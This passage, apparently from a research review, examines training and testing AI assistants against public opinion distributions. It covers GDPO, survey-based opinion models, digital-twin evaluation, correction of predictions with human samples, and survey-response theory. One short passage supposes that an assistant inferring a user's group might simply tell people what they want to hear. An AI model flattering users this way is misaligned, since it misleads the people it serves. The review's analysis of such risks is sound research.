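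With two replies, the method reproduces the 60/40 split exactly. In the three-way example, every ceiling is 50%, so the assistant gives each reply a third of the time, including the one nobody likes best.

For each group, Kim and colleagues divide how often the assistant gives the group's favourite by the group's share of the population. A method's score is the lowest of these ratios, and a score of 1 means perfect proportionality. On film rankings from 1,297 people, standard RLHF scored 0 because at least one group's favourite never appeared, while the new method scored 0.49. However, people preferred the new method's choices to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's.

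The results with a language model were much weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour out of ten, using comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. Their method scored 0.09, which means at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as its supporters' share warranted. DPO scored 0.00. In their other language-model tests, GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, so none of the language-model experiments used human opinions.

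A multiple-choice survey question asks each person for their first choice, so it measures the share of people who put each answer first, which comparisons leave undetermined. This argument for surveys doesn't depend on who the raters are.

### Training the opinion separately from the text

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, use survey shares as the training target. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes a model state an opinion, which they call a belief, and then write a reply that expresses it. The probability of a reply *y* to a question *x* is a sum over the possible beliefs *b*:

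$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} p_\theta(b \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid b, x)$$

The survey governs how often the model states each belief. GDPO marks beliefs with six special tokens, from 0 to 5, followed by a few words of description. A calibration loss then compares the model's probabilities for these tokens with the survey shares $p^*$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cal}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_{[0]} \mid x),\, p^*\big) - \log p_\theta(b \mid x)$$

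$b_{[0]}$ is the belief token and *b* is the whole stated belief. The KL term is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the survey shares, and the last term trains the model to produce the belief attached to each example.

A further loss teaches the model to write text that fits the belief. It is the ordinary DPO loss, except that every probability is conditional on a chosen belief $b_c$:

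$$\ell_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, b_c) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, b_c)$$

In this formula, $y_c$ is the reply that expresses the belief, and $y_r$ is a reply that expresses a different one. The score $s(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely a reply is under the model being trained than under the starting model, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Conditioning on the belief removes the conflict between raters. In pooled data, some people prefer "the government did well" to "the government did badly" and others prefer the reverse, but people who think the government did badly consistently prefer the second reply.

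Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on GlobalOpinionQA questions from the United States (469 questions), Pakistan (219) and South Africa (162). To make a training pair, they drew the accepted opinion with probability equal to its survey share and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. When any two opinions are paired, each is therefore the accepted one in proportion to its share, so the derivation above applies directly. They set *β* to 0.1.

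One survey question asked people to rate the European Union's response to climate change. 6% said it had done a very good job, 56% somewhat good, 24% somewhat bad and 8% very bad, and 6% gave no opinion. If a model started with equal probability on each answer, fully optimised DPO would make its probabilities proportional to the tenth power of these shares, which puts more than 99.9% on "somewhat good".

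In practice, training may not reach that optimum, but the results follow the same pattern. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the survey, where lower is better. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, comes before both DPO and GDPO.

| | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, supervised fine-tuning | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.295 |
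| GPT-2 Large, then DPO | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.482 |
| GPT-2 Large, then GDPO | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-2.8B, then DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Pythia-2.8B, then GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

Preference training with DPO moved every model's opinions further from the public's, while GDPO moved them closer. When Yao and colleagues trained with each of GDPO's losses alone, the calibration loss produced most of the match with the public, and the preference loss did not calibrate beliefs.

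Another measure is the reward margin, the gap between the implicit rewards of the accepted and rejected replies. Under DPO, the margin grew for majority opinions but was negative and kept falling for minority opinions. Under GDPO, it grew for both. A method that gives each reply a single score can hardly avoid DPO's result, because scoring the majority's preferred reply higher means scoring the minority's lower.

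These distances describe the belief that the model states, but the reply that follows often doesn't express it. Yao and colleagues had another language model judge whether each reply contained the stated opinion. It judged that only 47 to 63% of the GDPO models' replies did, which was still better than for DPO. They did not measure the distribution of opinions in the replies, which are what a user reads.

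The models are also small and old. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and has 774 million parameters, and Pythia has 2.8 billion. Neither was an assistant, and Yao and colleagues had to train a separate model for each country. They do not state whether the test questions were new to the models or reworded versions of training questions. This matters because a stand-in has to be useful on questions that no survey has asked.

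### Rewriting survey items as conversation

A survey item is a question with a list of options, and people don't talk to assistants that way. For each item, Yao and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imagine small talk in the country concerned, rephrase the question in several styles, and write one answer for each option without copying the option's wording. For the United States, this produced about 14,000 training examples in a smaller dataset and 177,000 in a larger one.

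The survey recorded which option people chose but not why, so GPT-3.5 had to supply the reasons, and it sometimes changed the opinion too. When asked whether they associate being nationalistic with Americans, 71% of respondents said yes. The reply GPT-3.5 wrote for "yes" describes nationalism as "a divisive force" and expresses doubt that all Americans embrace it, which reads more like a no. For people who had taken part in political or social activity "in the more distant past", it wrote a reply about online campaigns last year that raised money for social justice organisations. No respondent mentioned a campaign or a cause, and the survey had a separate option for the past year.

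Mapping the answers to every question onto six belief tokens also loses meaning. The tokens represent degrees of agreement, but many questions don't measure agreement. The mapping puts "next 10 years" at the top of the scale and "next 50 years" near the bottom, and groups "not a moral issue" with refusals to answer.

A model trained on this data learns to express opinions in the proportions found among Pakistanis, but with reasons that GPT-3.5 generated as ones a Pakistani might give. Yao and colleagues avoided generated reasons in a further experiment with Amazon film reviews, using the star rating as the belief and the reviewer's own words as the reply. GDPO again came closest to the real distribution. Pollsters could collect similar material by asking respondents to explain their answers, although this would cost far more than a multiple-choice poll.

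### Training on survey answers without exposing respondents

Survey answers cover religion, politics and sex, so a model trained on them might leak sensitive information. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a model on average World Values Survey answers from different regions. They found that an attacker with access to the model's weights had a good chance of identifying which region a record came from.

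Their defence relies on label differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one training label can change the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller *ε* gives more protection. The simplest way to provide this guarantee is randomised response. For a question with *K* possible answers, the developer keeps the true label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+K-1)$ and otherwise replaces it with one of the other answers at random. With four answers, the developer keeps 48% of the labels on average when *ε* is 1 and 98% when *ε* is 5.

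Qi and colleagues had a language model reword each of 94 survey questions 20 times, and kept all versions of a question together in either the training data or the test data. The best average error with randomised response was 0.089 of the answer scale, compared with 0.145 for the standard technique of adding noise during training and 0.092 with no privacy protection.

However, the best result came at an *ε* of 16. With four answers per question, the chance that the method altered even one of the 1,500 training labels at that setting is about one in two thousand. The apparent gain over unprotected training must therefore be chance variation between runs, and the privacy guarantee protects nobody. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of training records that draw on one person's answers.

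The labels are a bigger problem than the privacy for matching a public's opinions. Each question is labeled only with its median answer, so a question that divides a country 51 to 49 can get the same label as one on which 99% agree. Qi and colleagues also replaced the part of the model that writes text with one that outputs a rating, so the trained model can't hold a conversation.

In a separate test on GlobalOpinionQA, the researchers trained models on several sampled answers per question, which does preserve the shares. Similarity to the human distribution rose from 0.69 to 0.84 without privacy protection, and to almost the same level at an *ε* of 5. The models still exaggerated the leading opinion. With little or no effective noise, they put an average of 75% of their probability on the top answer, compared with 58% for humans.

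### Where an opinion model would enter

Yao and colleagues took their target shares from existing surveys. As Wu and colleagues point out, such shares are unavailable for new questions. A survey-trained opinion model could supply them, and GDPO would not need to change, because its calibration loss accepts any set of shares as its target. Yao and colleagues, for example, allow for a target that people set by hand for fairness.

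A developer would restate a question that users ask as a survey item with a list of answers. The opinion model would predict what share of the reference population would choose each answer. Another language model would write a reply for each answer. Training would then match the assistant's beliefs to the predicted shares, and what it writes to those beliefs.

The assistant would learn any error in the prediction. If the opinion model predicts 50% where a survey would have found 60%, the calibration loss will push the assistant towards 50% and be lowest there.

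Many requests to an assistant don't resemble poll questions, and Yao and colleagues suggest a way to handle them. They asked GPT-4o to state the belief behind raters' choices in 300 examples from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and grouped these beliefs into 23 statements. One was that an assistant should not promote illegal, harmful or unethical activities. An opinion model could predict what share of the public agrees with each statement.

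Matching every such share would be a mistake. If 5% of the public disagreed with that statement, a matched assistant would help one in twenty users who asked how to rob a casino. Yao and colleagues propose setting the shares deliberately on safety topics, so the developer rather than the public would decide them. Whether an assistant should match the public's shares on other topics is a separate dispute.

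No published study appears to have built this whole pipeline. SubPOP supplies predicted shares but trains no assistant on them. GDPO trains models only on measured shares, and Wu and Bodhwani's 2026 survey of the field describes it as matching countries' measured survey distributions. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) present an earlier method, Group Preference Optimization, as a drop-in replacement for a reward model. It predicts a group's preferences, but they tested it only on multiple-choice survey questions. Jo observes that few papers try to align a model's output distribution with people's.

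### What matching means in one conversation

GDPO does not specify how to turn a population's response distribution into the single reply a user sees. *A-IPO* (2025), which presents a later training method, explains that a developer can have the model either draw a belief at random according to its probabilities or always choose the most probable one. The second option loses the benefit of calibration, because every user then gets the most common answer.

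Drawing the assistant's opinion at random matches the public's mix of opinions only across many conversations. Two users who asked about the European Union's response to climate change, or one user who asked in two separate conversations, would get the same opinion only 38% of the time. Users couldn't tell from a single reply that the public is divided, or that the assistant's opinion was drawn at random.

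Social choice theorists call this rule a random dictatorship, since it amounts to picking one member of the public at random and letting that person decide. Kim and colleagues show that under this rule a tiny shift in opinion near a tie changes the assistant's behaviour only slightly, whereas under RLHF it can flip every reply. They also show that a group can't misreport its preferences to get its favourite reply more often than its share of the population. These properties are good for a voting rule or a model that simulates survey respondents, but they do little for someone who wants help thinking about climate policy.

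An assistant could instead fit its reply to a group the user names. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, used OpinionQA to train models to do this. The model receives a question and a group, such as liberals. It reasons in writing, then earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the group's most common one and 0 otherwise. Llama 3 8B chose that answer 72% of the time after this training, compared with 68% after ordinary fine-tuning.

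A user who asks for the typical liberal view gets a consistent reply, but the reward does not distinguish a group that splits 51 to 49 from one that agrees almost unanimously. On the marriage question, a reply fitted to Republicans would say that legalisation was bad for society, although 43% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said it was good. An opinion model's full distribution would let the assistant say how common that view is in the group.

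The reasons are also less reliable than the answers. A second model that read only the reasoning Llama 3 8B had written guessed Llama's answer correctly 70% of the time. If the assistant guesses the user's group without being asked, it may also just tell people what they want to hear.

The last option is to give everyone the same reply and include the shares in it. The assistant would say that 62% of people surveyed thought the European Union had done a good job, 32% thought it had done a bad one, and the rest had no opinion. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure, a question the shares answer directly. If a user asked whether the measure is a good idea, the assistant would still have to set out the arguments.

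Training an assistant to report shares takes much less training than GDPO because the assistant needs no calibrated opinions of its own. It has to look up a poll or, if none exists, consult the opinion model and say that the figure is an estimate. Errors are also easier to catch, because a wrong percentage is a false statement about the public that a pollster can check by asking people. If an assistant instead draws its opinions from a distribution with the same error, no single reply is false, and someone would have to collect thousands of replies to find the mistake.

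## The case for using the model only to test assistants

A developer can also use the opinion model only to test the finished assistant, not to train it, to find the groups whose views the assistant misrepresents most. Testers would not have to treat the public's answers as correct. If a third of some group believed that vaccines cause autism, the test would show a gap between that group and the assistant, but the developer would not have to close it.

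The main argument for using the model only in tests is that its errors then stay out of the assistant's replies and are easier to catch. An assistant trained on a wrong prediction repeats the error in every reply on the subject, and the developer gets no warning because the assistant's answers match the prediction. In a test, a wrong prediction produces a wrong figure in a report, which anyone can check by asking people the same question before acting on it. Checking is also affordable, because a test has a fixed list of questions and one ordinary survey could cover a good part of it.

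Sorensen and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, as they are readier to accept simulated jurors in training than in evaluation. Both positions guard against leaving people out of the process entirely. If a developer trained an assistant on a model's predictions and then tested it against the same predictions, the assistant would pass even if the predictions were wrong.

### Testing the stand-in first

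Someone has to test a model before anyone relies on it to test an assistant. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public input on AI, introduced a method for this, described in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical object, such as a jet engine, that engineers can run tests on. The project uses the term for a model that represents a person or a group.

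Testers give a language model a group's profile (region, age, religion, and whether its members live in a city) and the group's real answers to some questions. In the project's example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25. The prompt states that 70% of them find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and that 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what percentage would choose each answer to a new question about bonds with AI chatbots. The testers compare this prediction with the group's actual answers, though the announcement doesn't specify how they measure the difference.

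The project tests whether a model's predictions are accurate, whether they are equally accurate for different populations, and whether they improve when testers add information about the group. A model that relied on stereotypes would gain little from the added information. Unlike SubPOP, the project does no fine-tuning, so it tests general-purpose models with the survey answers in their prompts.

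The human answers come from the project's Global Dialogues, in which more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries took part in 2025. Participants discuss an issue in a structured online process, so their answers may differ from those an ordinary poll would collect. Narrow groups also have few respondents. A post by Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports a question with 1,023 respondents. If they were spread evenly over 70 countries, there would be about 15 per country, and a group defined by country, age, sex and place of residence might have only one or two. That would be too few to measure the group's distribution of answers accurately enough to score a model against it.

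Agnew writes that the method can identify communities that models systematically misrepresent. Neither that post nor the project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, gives a score for any model or group.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins of 1,784 people on 164 outcomes in 19 pre-registered studies and found their performance "underwhelming". The twins stereotyped people, differed too little from one another, showed ideological biases, and behaved more rationally than the people they copied. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as simulated participants, cites evidence that they may be less accurate for older people and historically disadvantaged groups. An assistant may misrepresent these same groups, so comparing it with the model could be least reliable for the people whose treatment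 testers most need to check.

The project also proposes a more ambitious use. *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf* argues that when many AI agents act together for people, small misunderstandings of their instructions can compound. It proposes adding a "representative agent", a model of the person or group that continually judges whether the other agents are serving them. The agent would represent people's immediate preferences, their goals, and the values they want respected along the way. If a state planned to phase out petrol cars, for example, each citizen's agent would receive a forecast of the effects on family finances and local air quality. Legislators could then see the conditions under which their constituents would accept the plan.

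The project would want such an agent to pass a "Volitional Turing Test", meaning that people could not tell its choices from their own. But an anchor corrects other systems while they run, so its errors would spread much as errors in a training target would. The argument for using opinion models only in tests therefore supports the evaluation framework but not the anchor.

### Running a test

The testers first choose a reference population, the groups within it, and a list of questions. They should do this before seeing any results, since they could otherwise pick questions that support a conclusion they already hold.

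Next they find the assistant's response distribution by asking each question many times and recording how often it gives each answer. One answer per question is not enough. If the public divides 20/45/25/10 over four ordered answers, an assistant that always gives the second answer has a Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from the public, as a fraction of the scale's length, and no other single answer would do better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* collected one answer per question in each condition and measured gaps of 0.27 to 0.37 between models and national populations. Much of this difference may come from comparing a single answer with a divided public.

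The testers also have to count refusals. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable answer to 79% of questions when asked to predict how a person from a given country would respond, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Scores based only on usable answers therefore cover different questions for the two models.

The opinion model then predicts the distribution of each group's answers, and the testers calculate its distance from the assistant's distribution. On a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference between the two percentages of "yes".

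### Assistants' answers change with the format

The assistant's distribution of answers can depend on how the testers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some runs they reversed the order of the answers, and in others they changed whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the answer.

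They compared the resulting shifts with the variation in people's answers between 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. One step on a four-point scale is a third of its length, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on a third of the questions would shift its average answer by 0.11. A tester who used a single format might place an assistant closest to one country when another format would have placed it closest to another.

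The results of indirect tests were also unstable. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated them. Asking a model to give reasons before its rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. So did giving it the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach.

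Removing the neutral option can change a study's conclusion. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues reproduced the unequal preferences with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. This could mean that it has no preference, or that it learned to avoid the question during training.

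Newer models' answers also depend on how testers ask. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting*, asking a question in a country's own language instead of English moved the four models' answers by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change of language brought the answers almost no closer to those of people who speak it.

People's survey answers also depend on wording, so testers should give the assistant the question as the survey respondents saw it, and then vary it. Johnson (2026) found in *Measuring the Machine* that LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, gave different answers depending on whether a question described family as "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson's own benchmark averages over several paraphrases of each question. With two option orders, two reply formats and two paraphrases, a tester would have eight versions of a question. If the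 assistant's answers vary more between versions than they differ from the public's, the test hasn't shown a bias.

### When the opinion model's error is as large as the bias

Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the opinion model predicts that 50% of the public would. The test shows a gap of 0.10. SubPOP's average error is also about 0.10, and if the model is that far off on this question, the gap could be an illusion. The possible range follows from the triangle inequality:

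$$|d(A,M) - d(M,H)| \;\le\; d(A,H) \;\le\; d(A,M) + d(M,H)$$

If the assistant's answers and the public's actual answers each measure 0.10 away from the opinion model's prediction, the true gap between the assistant and the public lies between 0 and 0.20. For example, if the assistant says "yes" 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the public might say "yes" 60% of the time, which the assistant matches exactly, or 40% of the time, which puts the assistant 20 points off.

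Averaging over many questions helps if the model's errors are random, but they may not be. The assistant and the opinion model are both language models trained on similar text, so they may be biased in the same direction. If the assistant answers "yes" 60% of the time, the model predicts 55%, and the public's true share is 45%, the test measures a bias of 5 points when the real bias is 15.

Errors in the opinion model can also distort comparisons between groups. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans would say "yes", an assistant that does so 60% of the time is equally far from both. But if the opinion model predicts 65% and 45%, an error of only five points for each group, the assistant appears three times as far from Republicans as from Democrats.

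### Correcting the prediction with a human sample

Testers can measure these errors by asking real people. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of combining a small human sample with a larger number of predictions. In a simple version, the estimate of the public's share is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction *f* over *N* people who represent the population, based on their traits $\tilde{X}_i$. The second is the average difference between the real answers $Y_j$ of *n* polled people and the model's predictions for them. This correction removes the model's average error even if nobody knows its cause. However, the polled people must come from the same population as the *N* people, and the model must not have trained on the polled people's answers.

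The average prediction in the example above was 50%. Suppose the testers poll 400 randomly chosen adults and 44% answer "yes", while the model's predictions for those 400 average 51%. The correction is −7 points, so the estimate falls to 43%. The assistant's gap from the public is then 17 points, with a margin of error of about five points.

The poll alone would have given 44%, with nearly the same margin of error. The model adds so little because traits such as age and party are weak predictors of how any one person will answer. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. By a rough calculation, this implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between the predictions and people's actual decisions. In another study,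 with 100 human responses, the gain was equivalent to adding at most 14% more responses. For a share near one half, a 14% gain would reduce the margin of error from about 9.8 points to 9.2.

Checking is most expensive for the groups that polls cover worst. A pollster sampling at random from the whole population would need 20,000 respondents to get 400 people from a group that makes up 2% of it. With 100 people from the group, the margin of error would be about as large as the 10-point bias the testers are trying to measure.

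### Which claims need human data

Hullman and colleagues propose different standards for exploratory and confirmatory research. Researchers can use simulated participants to look for hypotheses, compare possible designs or find faults in a questionnaire, as long as they then test the promising ideas on people. A confirmatory claim about people needs human data and an explicit correction like the one above. Evidence that a model matched people in a related study is not enough, even if researchers improved the match by fine-tuning.

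They give two conditions under which a model's answers could replace people's without correction. First, the model's training data should not include any of the questions that researchers want to study, since the model may have memorised the results. Second, its errors must not change the quantity being estimated, which in practice means they should be unrelated to the traits under study. Researchers can meet the first condition by using a model with published training data, but they could hardly confirm the second without the human answers they hoped to avoid collecting. In a simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate still produced an estimate off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

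Applied to tests of assistants, their distinction leads to requirements like these:

| Claim | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| These 30 questions are worth putting to people | None in advance |
| Assistant A is closer to the public than assistant B | Answers to some of the questions, to see whether the ranking holds |
| The opinion model's average error on this list of 1,000 questions is about 0.10 | Answers to a random selection from the list |
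| The assistant is 10 points away from Mormons on immigration | A random sample of Mormons large enough for a margin of error well below 10 points |

Hullman and colleagues set no minimum sample size. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the model's bias reliably. They ask whether researchers who had collected that many answers would be just as happy using those answers alone.

For the third claim in the table, the number of questions matters as well as the number of people. If a tester polled people on 50 questions drawn at random from the 1,000, and the model's errors on them averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average error on the whole list would probably lie between 0.086 and 0.114. This estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the questions, because every question on the list had the same chance of selection. It does not show how large the error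 is on any one question outside the 50.

The opinion model is most useful for the first claim, since nobody can afford to poll every group on every question. But the model's own errors will have widened many of the largest apparent gaps. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Testers should expect many of the gaps they find to shrink or disappear when they poll people. They should also poll people on some questions that showed no gap, to find biases the model missed.

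### When developers train to the test

A critic can reply that a test doesn't stay separate from training for long, because developers who know how an assistant will be scored have a reason to improve the score. Johnson describes the general worry as "What we measure, we amplify." *Democracy and AI* reports that evaluations on the Collective Intelligence Project's Weval platform, where the project has also deployed the digital twin framework, influenced how developers tuned their models in 2025. The project counts this influence as a success. It also plans a set of tests of truthfulness and impartiality that laboratories could optimise for directly during training.

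Optimising an assistant to match an opinion model's predictions would recreate the problem that using the model only for testing was meant to avoid. The assistant would take on the model's errors and get a perfect score for doing so. Even without training on the test, a developer who compares 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one whose answers are closest to the predictions is selecting for agreement with the opinion model, including its errors.

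Testers can make it harder for developers to exploit the model's errors by keeping the questions secret and replacing them between releases. The errors remain, however, and a developer can still learn from repeated scores which way the predictions lean. A stronger safeguard is to base the decision to release an assistant on new answers from people, and to use the opinion model only to choose the questions. The developer would then pay for a survey before each release, which costs far less than polling people on every training example but gives up much of the speed that made the model attractive.

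## The objection that survey answers are shallow and depend on wording

The earlier sections treated survey results as the truth and counted an opinion model's distance from them as its error. But survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether the results measure opinions that people really hold. If many respondents have no settled view, or would change their answers if the question were worded slightly differently, even a model with no error would only predict how people fill in questionnaires.

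### People who answer differently the second time

The political scientist Philip Converse started the argument in 1964 with a panel study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times.

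Gradual changes of opinion would not explain the pattern, because they would have made the 1960 answers closer to those of 1958 than to those of 1956, and both earlier years predicted the 1960 answers equally well. Converse concluded that on a given issue some people have a firm opinion and the rest answer more or less at random. Survey researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. His model fitted the answers almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. It fitted slightly less well on other issues, where he thought a small third group had really changed their minds.

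Some arithmetic shows what this would mean for a typical question. If a share *s* of the public holds firm and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.30, so only 30% of respondents would have an opinion. The others would pull the poll result towards 50%. If people with opinions split 80/20 in favour, the poll would report 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 50% = 59% in favour. An opinion model that predicted 59% would match the poll exactly but understate support among people with opinions by 21 points.

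Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, show similar instability over only six months. In 1980, interviewers asked roughly 830 Americans twice whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a mistake. Respondents could also say that they hadn't thought about it.

| | January 1980 | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with Russia | 41% | 42% |
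| Middle of the scale | 18% | 17% |
| Be tougher | 32% | 28% |
| Unsure | 9% | 13% |

Only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Yet the share of the whole sample giving each answer barely changed. An opinion model learns these shares, not individual answers, so a defender can say that its target is stable even if individual answers are not. But stable shares are not evidence that people hold opinions, because random answers would also produce them, just as a thousand people tossing coins will get about 500 heads every time.

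### Vague minds or vague questions

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied to Converse in 1975 that most people do have stable attitudes but surveys measure them badly. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions". A respondent who has a definite view of Russia still has to guess what "trying hard to get along" involves and which of seven points on a scale matches that view. These guesses may differ from one interview to the next.

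On Achen's account, a person's answer at time *t* is a fixed attitude *τ* plus a random error $e_t$. The correlation between any two interviews is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Because this formula does not include the time between interviews, Achen's theory predicts the same pattern that led Converse to conclude that people were answering at random.

Three interviews may not be enough to distinguish a public that mostly has no opinion from one whose opinions a survey records with a lot of noise. If the public divides evenly on a question and 65% of people give the same answer twice, Converse's model explains this with 30% who never change their answer and 70% who toss a coin. But agreement would also be 65% if half the public said "yes" 77.4% of the time and the other half said "yes" 22.6% of the time, so that everyone leaned one way but nobody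 was perfectly consistent. Both publics would also produce 47.5% agreement over three interviews.

Converse responded to the complaint about vague questions by looking at people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on it were much more stable. He argued that if the wording were at fault, interested people should have struggled with it too. This is good evidence that interest matters, but interested people may also be better at working out what a vague question means.

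Achen's position also has a weakness. Measurement error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical question, but Zaller and Feldman object that nobody had explained what the error consisted of or how it arose.

### Whatever comes to mind

Their own explanation is that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, rather than a fixed attitude or no views at all. Someone who thinks of Pentagon waste when asked about defence spending may well answer based on that one consideration.

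The theory has three axioms:

- **Ambivalence.** Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
- **Response.** People answer by averaging the considerations that are in their minds at that moment.
- **Accessibility.** Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but recent ones are more likely to do so, including any that the questionnaire has just raised.

A teacher told a survey interviewer in May 1987 that the government must spend more because there was a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and said nothing about schools. Converse would count this as a non-attitude and Achen as measurement error, but the teacher seems to have held both views sincerely and thought of a different one each time.

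Zaller and Feldman tested the theory by asking people for their thoughts on survey questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. They interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the sample gave their thoughts just before answering each question, and the other half just after. About 75% of those told to stop and think first showed some ambivalence, compared with 36 to 48% of those asked afterwards, depending on the issue.

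The thoughts people reported also predicted their answers, with an average correlation of 0.70 when they reported them after answering and 0.40 when they reported them before. The higher figure may be inflated, because people who have just chosen an answer have a reason to justify it. Zaller and Feldman concede that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers. Coders also disagreed on 10 to 15% of cases.

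This theory's most important consequence for an opinion model is that changing a question can change which considerations people think of, and so change the result.

### The same public at 37% and 73%

Survey researchers measure the effect of a question's wording or context with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of the questionnaire. Because the halves are alike on average, any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the versions.

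Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which interviewers asked half the sample whether the United States should let in communist reporters, and 37% said yes. The interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should let in American reporters, which most people favoured. When these respondents then heard the same question about communist reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because the first question had made them think about fairness.

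A model trained on the first half would learn that the public opposes admitting the reporters by almost two to one, while one trained on the second half would learn that the public supports it by more than two to one. The two targets are 0.36 apart, more than three times SubPOP's average error.

Training on both halves would not solve the problem, because SubPOP's prompts leave out the questions that came earlier in the survey. The two halves would produce identical prompts with different answers, and the prediction that minimises the average KL divergence is the mean of the two results, 55%, which is 18 points from each. More data of the same kind would not bring the prediction closer to either result.

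Differences in wording are easier for a model to learn, because they appear in the prompt. A well-known example comes from the General Social Survey, which also supplied SubPOP's test questions. The survey asks some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, between a fifth and a quarter of those asked about welfare said "too little", compared with almost two thirds of those asked about assistance to the poor.

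An opinion model trained on both wordings could predict both results accurately, but a developer would still have to decide which one to use as the target. An assistant trained to match the welfare figure would seldom favour more spending, while one trained to match the other figure usually would.

Defenders of surveys can say that these are different questions, because "welfare" suggests particular programmes and the people who claim them, so a person can consistently want less of it and more help for the poor. That may be right, but a user who asks an assistant whether the government should do more for people in poverty has used neither phrase, and survey answers to that wording might differ from both earlier results.

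Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that reframing questions shifted support in only two of the four issue areas tested. Zaller and Feldman cite research showing that such changes affect all types of respondents, so a developer could not remove the problem by discarding people who know little about politics.

Most studies of wording effects in language models have tested models without survey training. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models questions whose wording is known to affect people's answers. The models generally didn't change their answers as people do, but they did change them after alterations that make no significant difference to people, such as typing errors. In 2025, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier varied questions from the World Values Survey and found that all nine of their models favoured whichever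 answer came last. These results, and the unstable answers that Khan and colleagues found in assistants, suggest that a general model's sensitivity to wording is a poor guide to the public's.

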